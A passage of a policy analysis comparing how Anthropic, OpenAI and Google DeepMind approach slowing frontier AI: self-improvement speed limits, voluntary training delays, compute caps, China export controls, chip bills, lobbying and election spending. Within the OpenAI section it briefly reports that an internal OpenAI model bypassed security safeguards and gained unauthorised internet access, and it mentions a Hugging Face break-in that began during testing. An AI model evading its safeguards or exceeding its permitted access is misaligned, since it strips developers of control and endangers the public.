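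Four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, an extra year would take a wait of nearly six months. Gould and Bostock's figures suggest the wait would have to be even longer, because their 14-day wait, which produces a 37-day delay, adds more delay per day of waiting than their 60-day wait. The agency could order a wait that long under Amodei's proposal, but each new model would then be kept out of capabilities research for about as long as it currently takes to train the next one.

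Competition with China also limits how long the wait could be. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would allow a wait of four months but not two years. Amodei's answer includes tighter export controls to widen the lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

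### What Anthropic did on its own

Alongside the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though researchers can still use it for safety and security work. Lifland estimates that continuing this policy throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and most white-collar automation by about four.

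The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the proposed 14-day waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a far more dangerous AI. Six waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days, or less if research continued with the previous model. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

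Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It planned to use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and he promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

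The company used the time to move dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is a lot when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose customers if a pretraining run is late, but its smaller-scale research on the next models has continued, and so has its rivals' work.

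Outsiders also can't easily check what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October IPO filings. Since false statements to investors carry legal risks, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something.

The 14-day trial raises a similar problem, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. A project to help people understand a model's reasoning could also show them how to make it reason better. Embedded evaluators could check how the company classifies its research, and METR has begun assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices. But thezvi writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect their trade secrets.

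These delays are all voluntary, and Parekh notes that Amodei called them experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's new policy in February made a pause depend on its lead over rivals, but Amodei did not make the six-week delay conditional on other labs doing the same.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called their essay "People must remain in control of the future". They argue that even an AI with perfectly human values could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they propose two principles:

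- Superintelligence should be able to exceed human intelligence only up to a limit. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.
- Developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each of a series of capability thresholds.

The first principle is an unusual proposal from a frontier developer because it could apply even to a system that passed every alignment test. The second resembles Amodei's fifth principle. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

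OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its results. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. It also doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its score.

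Diario TI also notes that the essay gives governments no specific role. The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In 2023 OpenAI had at least suggested an international authority with inspectors. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, but under their proposal the labs would decide when that control was in danger.

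OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the essay calls a "real competitive cost". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. This conditional pause was broader than Anthropic's six-week delay because it stopped evaluation as well as training. But OpenAI set the condition itself and acted after an accident, whereas Anthropic's delay was precautionary.

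### The states' suit against OpenAI

The eight states suing OpenAI want a court to impose such conditions on testing advanced models and on creating models capable of recursive self-improvement.

The focus on testing makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test. But a company also needs tests to check whether its safeguards work, so a court would have to tell safe tests from dangerous ones, perhaps by requiring better isolation.

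Requiring OpenAI to first ensure that self-improving models will be aligned would be a much bigger step. If nobody can ensure that, the order would stop OpenAI's work on them indefinitely. It would not bind Anthropic or Google, which could continue unless the states sued them too. OpenAI accepts in its essay that developers should demonstrate safeguards before they go further, but the states' conditions would differ because a judge could enforce them and OpenAI could not relax them to keep up with a rival.

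### Why no lab supports a compute cap

Amodei prefers blocking individual models to limiting computation, as Hot Air notes in its summary of the fifth principle. Blocking targets dangerous models and leaves other research alone. But like other rules based on capability, it requires officials to predict what a model will be able to do, and to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but he thinks the current science of risk assessment makes disputes over these judgements nearly unavoidable. He would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research.

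*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how such a cap might work. Each company would log the chip type, hours, model and purpose for all its computing, then publish the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% of the company's computing to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company could therefore keep selling its existing products while developing new ones more slowly.

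Unlike the cap on individual training runs that many pessimists want, a limit on research computing would also slow the search for more efficient training methods, because researchers need chips to test them. But such a limit would still let a company eventually complete a dangerous model if the work stayed within the budget.

Companies could cheat by labelling capabilities research as safety work or customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that basic record-keeping could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Amodei's waiting period would need similar records, because an inspector would have to know which model researchers had used and why.

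The labs' positions on what the law should require are as follows:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional pause | Yes, in Amodei's essay, but the October draft requires imminent danger and a judge's approval | Wants shared industry standards, with no legal enforcer named | Hassabis would let a standards body coordinate a slowdown if the danger was serious |
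| Speed limit on self-improvement | Yes, initially 60 to 90 days | No legal proposal, though it suggested a yearly limit on capability growth in 2023 | No specific proposal |
| Compute cap | No, Amodei prefers to block individual models | No specific proposal | No specific proposal |
| Halt | No, Amodei calls it "infeasible and undesirable" | No, Altman says pacing does not mean stopping | No specific proposal |

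Amodei argues against a halt on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. The first argument is an objection only to stopping alone, and it would be much weaker if China stopped too. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would matter a lot to a pessimist. If he would support one, Anthropic could campaign for an international halt now and keep competing until it arrived. Otherwise, Anthropic and the pessimists disagree about the goal as well as how to reach it.

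Representative Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei's essay the same day. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Anthropic does better than its rivals on direction because Amodei is the only one of the three chief executives to ask for a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made sacrifices through voluntary delays, though Anthropic also dropped the promise that could have required the largest sacrifice. On reach, a power to block training would bring a halt much closer, but Anthropic has not yet put the version in Amodei's essay into a bill.

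## Do export controls bring a halt closer or speed up the race?

American export controls have probably slowed China's AI developers, though the best Chinese models were still only about six months behind in late 2026. Anthropic wants tighter controls, partly so that American labs can go more slowly. The problem for a pessimist is that the same controls also suit a company or government that only wants to win, and the chip bills before Congress would not make any American lab use its lead to be more cautious.

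### How the controls work

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip there needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse it or attach conditions. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips.

Export controls restrict chips mainly by performance, so a manufacturer can design one that falls just below the limit. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND says that Nvidia did this with the H800, which he considers as effective as the chips Washington had restricted. Officials tightened the rules in October 2023. By then DeepSeek had probably bought the H800s it reported using to train its V3 model, as Clark (2025) told Congress in written answers for Anthropic.

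The Trump administration later loosened the limit. From January 2026, it considered applications to sell China the H200 case by case. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions: testing in the United States before export, a cap on shipments at half of American sales, and a 25% levy. According to Lau and colleagues, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

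Smugglers bypass the licences. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips over the internet, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to start closing this loophole.

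Location checks are meant to catch smuggling after a sale. One possible method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough response proves that the chip is nearby, though it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

### What Anthropic has asked for

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made many people think the export controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made the controls "even more existentially important". In a passage that ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes, he reasoned that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI. China might then put more of its talent and money into military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China couldn't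 get those chips, the United States and its allies would be ahead, at least for a while. He wanted democracies to have better models so that they could prevail, which is a different aim from gaining time for safety work.

Three months later Anthropic commented on the diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, adversaries faced strict ones, and most other countries were in between. Middle-tier buyers could get the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic warned that smugglers could place repeated orders just under this limit, and asked the government to lower it and spend more on enforcement. It also wanted the government to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments.

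Anthropic asked for a stricter version of the diffusion rule, but the rule's licence-free limit was still over 100 times the size of the 16-chip cluster that the MIRI treaty would make countries register. The Trump administration then stopped enforcing the rule and moved to rescind it.

Anthropic also opposed the H200 sales. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei compared exporting Nvidia chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In February he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, who was preparing a bill to restrict the sales (Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026)). In June he called two of the pending chip bills "a good first step". By September Anthropic supported three, and in an essay on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to pass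 all three.

### The three chip bills

| Bill | What it would do | Gap it is meant to close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | The president's freedom to approve sales, and remote rental |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
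| MATCH Act | Restrict more chipmaking tools and press allies to do the same | Chinese factories' access to foreign tools |

The OVERWATCH Act was originally meant to let Congress review chip licences the same way it reviews large arms sales. Eastland says in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act's latest text would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe it as a permanent ban.

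The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt restrictions similar to America's. After that, the United States could act alone under the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some foreign goods that use American technology (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). That would affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The original bill would have barred toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened this, and the companies would now need American permission instead.

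Sponsors want to pass all three bills as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, was in the Senate's version in 2025, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. This time the Senate's version contained all three bills, and the White House had given technical help. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to agree to include them. Both houses still had to pass the final text.

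It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's support mattered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the OVERWATCH Act in January, before Amodei's Senate meetings. A scandal at Nvidia gave the bills more momentum in the autumn. *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese agent with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded, but sponsors of the bills cited the affair within days.

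### Where OpenAI, Google and Nvidia stand

In September the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, asked Congress to remove the three bills from the defence bill. Anthropic quit the group over the request. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were members, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and an ITI spokesperson said its membership was "aligned" against the bills.

This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI and Google. A trade group can overstate its members' agreement, and a company may not think one disagreement is worth resigning over. But Anthropic did resign, so it cared more about the bills than the labs that stayed did.

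Nvidia's position is much clearer because it has the most to lose. Huang once estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight the GAIN AI Act. Huang told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, which was close to what the act would have required.

Nvidia has also changed its position on tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called the Chip Security Act's mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require overseas companies that rent out its chips to use software that can locate the chips for American government audits. That weakens the claim that tracking can't work, though smugglers might still be able to defeat it.

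### How much have the controls slowed China?

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

Half a year is a small gap for such a large shortage. If efficiency triples each year, as the MIRI team estimates from the figure it cites, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power might be up to two and a half years behind. This comparison is crude, because no lab puts all its chips into one model and China's supply is growing too. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers are making up much of the shortage in other ways. Smuggling and overseas rental don't fully explain this. Chinese labs are also inventive, and Anthropic accuses them of large-scale distillation, which means training a model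 on the answers of a better one.

Chinese executives give the best evidence that the controls have an effect. Anthropic's paper cites leaders of top Chinese labs who call a chip shortage a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executives may have hoped to persuade Washington to sell them more chips, and Anthropic selected the quotations. But Qian, who is sceptical of much of the talk about a race, also writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips and memory are what hold China back.

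Export controls aren't the only cause of the gap, though. Qian estimates that pay at Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level, and 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Chinese labs would probably trail somewhat even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

Heim thinks the controls work slowly. DeepSeek reportedly acquired 20,000 older A100 chips before the restrictions, enough to train a frontier model of the time. A stockpile of that size would matter much less if training a model took millions of chips.

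Critics argue that the controls will backfire by helping China's chipmakers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after which foreign manufacturers built satellites with no American parts. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both could be right, because Huawei can sell many more chips and still fall further behind Nvidia.

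### Would a bigger lead make America more careful?

Amodei argued in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers who have not slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room". Anthropic argued in its May paper that a close race pressures companies to skip safety tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

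A lead of six and a half months would be long enough for Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement, but not for the extra year or two he wants for alignment research. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is within the range of Greenblatt's Plan B, so even a pessimist who doubts Amodei's motives has some reason to want the controls.

But someone has to decide to use the lead to slow down. In the May paper's good future, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and "the lead is growing". It would be shrinking if the US were using it to slow down. The paper also calls for democracies to adopt AI faster and sell it around the world. Amodei's September essay is more useful to a pessimist because it connects the lead to a slowdown, but the chip bills only hold China back and don't include the slowdown.

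Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". Qian worries that extending the lead will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development. A law could avoid this by tying limits on speed to the size of the lead, for example by lengthening the waiting period whenever an agency found that the lead had grown.

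The US doesn't need a larger lead over China to adopt most safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, and that the US has about ten times as much computing power as China. Congress could therefore require testing and audits now. Competition with China is a serious objection only to a long slowdown, which PauseAI wants China to join.

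### Do the controls make an agreement with China harder?

Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and that these talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In his June essay, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, giving other countries a growing reason to join and accept the same safety rules. The last step of his September plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he suggests a speed limit on self-improvement, compares it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thinks it is just about possible.

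SALT is an awkward precedent for negotiating from a long lead, because the talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was reaching rough parity with the United States in long-range missiles. A side that is far ahead has less reason to accept limits, and its rival may suspect that an agreement would keep it behind.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If Chinese leaders believed that, they would have strong reasons to steal American models or race harder, but also a reason to negotiate. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States could control an AI that powerful. This is close to the pessimist's objection that an American lead doesn't help if American labs lose control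 of their models first.

The early signs from China were poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing might have rejected a friendlier proposal too, but Zvi, who supports export controls, thinks Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" does harm, as he writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. A company could argue for controls as a temporary measure until both countries agree to a halt, which would give Beijing less reason to see them as a plan to win.

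Export controls also give the US government something to offer, such as legal access to chips in exchange for inspections. A permanent ban under the OVERWATCH Act could make such an offer harder, because a president might need Congress to change the law first.

### Would the tracking help to enforce a halt?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the approach that supporters of a halt also rely on. If the Chip Security Act passes, officials will have to set standards for locating chips, and manufacturers will have to make those standards work on a large scale. The MATCH Act could also help, because inspectors could monitor advanced chip production more easily if it stayed in a few places.

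The tracking would still be far from what a halt needs. It would cover chips sent abroad, while frontier American companies could keep training on chips at home. The information would go to the US government, which China has no reason to trust as an inspector. Esposito and Sergi report that worries about tracking in Nvidia's hardware have already caused friction with Beijing. If the restrictions push Chinese companies towards Huawei, American tracking will miss more of the world's AI chips, and a treaty would then need inspectors inside Chinese factories and data centres.

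A law could extend the same technology to American data centres, where it would help enforce a compute cap. Anthropic, though, argues for tracking as a way to stop smugglers.

Anthropic asked for stricter export controls than the trade group that represents OpenAI, Google and Nvidia did. It gave up its membership in the group and some goodwill to do so, but the controls mostly hurt chipmakers and Chinese rivals. There is little evidence that Anthropic's support decided what happened to the bills. The bills would create part of the chip tracking that a halt needs, but they would not give anyone the power to stop an American lab.

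## What do the labs' lobbying budgets and election spending show?

Anthropic has spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI since 2025, and it helped fund groups that support candidates who want to regulate AI. OpenAI's president helped fund a group that tried to defeat one of those candidates. The two labs differ more clearly in this spending than in most of their essays, but Anthropic's spending has not visibly changed a law, and the company could easily afford it.

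Spending is harder to take back than an essay, and American law makes companies report much of it.

### What companies have to disclose

A company that lobbies the federal government has to file a quarterly report that estimates its spending to the nearest $10,000, names its lobbyists, and lists the subjects they raised and the offices they contacted. The company does not have to say which side it took. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, readers have to check a company's public statements to learn whether it supported a bill, and the amount it spent doesn't prove that it got what it wanted. For example, Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about export controls, but both reported lobbying on them in the third quarter of 2026.

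The two labs also use a definition of lobbying that covers only the federal government, so their federal totals leave out whatever they spent on the three state frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Other companies use different accounting methods, so some comparisons are inexact. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the figures on the companies' own forms add up to $5.79 million, and attributes the difference to the accounting methods.

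Disclosure of election spending has a bigger gap. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate, but it must name its donors. Some non-profits can also spend money on politics without naming their donors. If a company gives to one of these non-profits, the public may find out only if the company announces it.

### How much the labs spent on lobbying

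Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its spending then grew much faster than OpenAI's:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $720,000 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $3.13 million | $2.99 million |
| January to September 2026 | $5.64 million | About $3.7 million |

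Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of the quarterly filings collected by the database Legilist. Most of OpenAI's totals come from Ithildin, an unsigned compilation that deserves some caution, though its total is consistent with the $890,000 OpenAI reported in its own filing for the last quarter of 2025.

Both labs still spend much less than the large technology companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.10 million in 2025 and Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026, Google spent $3.57 million and Meta $5.99 million (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Quarterly spending has grown fairly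 slowly, from $3 million for Google and $5.1 million for Meta in the third quarter of 2023. The totals also cover privacy, children's safety and other subjects that have little to do with frontier models, so they don't show how much the companies spend fighting AI rules.

### Which bills they named

Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about the issues it lobbies on. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names all three chip bills, two bills on military AI, three on jobs and the economy, and two on protecting children. It doesn't name any bill that would set general safety rules for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act could not have appeared there, because its sponsors introduced it three weeks after the quarter ended. The June draft that preceded it could have appeared, but Anthropic may have counted it under a broad entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

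Some of the lobbying concerned Anthropic's disputes with the government. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million from January to March, when it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it listed military procurement and acceptable use among the subjects of its lobbying. The company's total therefore overstates what it spent pushing for safety laws, though the filings don't show by how much.

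OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, names no bills, only topics such as cybersecurity and copyright. Some of its earlier filings did name bills, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, according to Legis1. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was lobbying on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The antitrust protection could matter for a slowdown, because rival labs that agree to limit their progress risk breaking antitrust law. It could also just help them warn each other about security flaws.

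### Do the labs pay trade groups to oppose their own positions?

A company also lobbies through the trade associations it pays to join, and these may oppose bills the company supports. The Information Technology Industry Council opposed the three chip bills that Anthropic supported. Anthropic quit the council in September 2026 and so stopped paying for lobbying against its own position.

The council had also supported the June draft, which included a three-year preemption clause. If Anthropic was already a member then, it did not leave over preemption. OpenAI and Google stayed in the council after the chip dispute, but neither had campaigned for the chip bills, so staying did not contradict their lobbying. Google also belongs to CCIA, whose campaign for a single national rulebook matches what Google asked the White House for in 2025.

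### Who paid for the election campaigns

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in 2025, is the largest of the industry's political groups. It had raised more than $100 million by that December, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would preempt state rules.

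Brockman and his wife donated as individuals, so their donations do not commit OpenAI to anything. But he is still the company's president, and his money went to opponents of state regulation. Those donations are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position by September 2026, when it was asking states to adopt new safeguards.

Anthropic gave company money to the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was a fifth of what Leading the Future had raised by then. In April Anthropic also set up a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law limits each of them to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). The committee is therefore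 weaker evidence about the company than the $20 million gift is.

Meta set up two super PACs of its own and put $65 million into politics. It later withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom thezvi quotes. Schleifer called the refund "pretty unusual", and thezvi took it as a sign that the opponents of regulation were losing ground. Meta might also have decided that the spending wasn't helping it. The remaining $40 million was still twice Anthropic's gift to Public First Action.

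### The Bores race

The two sides opposed each other in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat on 23 June 2026. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran on a platform that included independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible "kill switch". Leading the Future had named him as its first target in November 2025, before Governor Hochul signed the weakened version of his bill.

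Its advertisements mostly avoided AI safety. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, although one of the group's donors co-founded the company. Bores says he quit over Palantir's work on immigration enforcement.

Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million (AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026)). Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, accused Anthropic, its investors and its "dark-money groups" of trying to send Bores to Congress.

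Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts AI groups' total spending at more than $27 million, including over $8 million from Leading the Future. The remaining $19 million or so supported Bores, so his side outspent the industry's by more than two to one.

The result doesn't establish that Leading the Future's money won the race, or that the money made no difference. Lasher was the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman and the governor had both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help him. When Bloomberg's money is added to Leading the Future's, the two sides spent nearly the same amount. Transformer notes that some people have argued the attacks only made Bores better known.

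Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about this seat. Transformer compares the group's approach to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 to make an example of him. Bores warned that the attacks would discourage others from regulating AI. Anthropic's money probably weakened this threat, because legislators who expect to be attacked for proposing a safety law can now also hope for help. But nobody has shown that the money changed any legislator's behavior.

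The race also gives some evidence of what Anthropic's money bought. Leading the Future claimed, in AP's words, that Bores was "bought and paid for". Four months later, Bores publicly criticised Anthropic's draft bill for being weaker than some state laws. Anthropic had also not endorsed the original RAISE Act, so it was helping a politician who wanted stricter rules than it did.

Opponents of state regulation had more money nationally. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was clearly wrong about Manhattan.

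### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They also took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. This could matter for AI companies because state attorneys general enforce the frontier laws and can sue.

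In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of human extinction. The poll is good evidence that voters want politicians to act on AI, but weak evidence that they want a law on frontier models.

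Several winners have more specific plans. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat there, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause on AI development.

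None of this shows that the AI groups' spending changed the result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Leading the Future and Anthropic's committee also both present themselves as open to either party, so a Democratic victory was not a win for one group over the other.

### How much did it cost Anthropic?

Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the prospectus for its planned share sale, as reported in CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká*. Its federal lobbying over the same period cost less than two cents for every $100 of that revenue. At that rate of revenue, Anthropic took in as much as its $20 million gift to Public First Action about every four hours.

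Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also disappears when lobbying spending is measured against revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent about 1.5 cents on federal lobbying per $100 of revenue, and Anthropic spent about 1.2 cents.

In November Anthropic was offering investors shares at a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion. Political donations of this size would hardly affect that value. The six-week training delay was probably a more expensive commitment.

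Anthropic probably risked more politically than financially. Leading the Future's donors included major Trump supporters, and Anthropic was funding the opposing side while it needed the Trump administration's help with its legislative proposals and its dispute with the Pentagon.

The direction of Anthropic's spending counts in its favor, because it gave company money to supporters of regulation while OpenAI's president funded their opponents. The amount is weaker evidence, since the sums were small for a company its size, though it also risked some political goodwill. In the one race where the effect of the spending would have been easiest to see, Anthropic's side lost, and its defeated candidate had wanted a way to shut down dangerous models.

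## Could commercial self-interest explain the same record?

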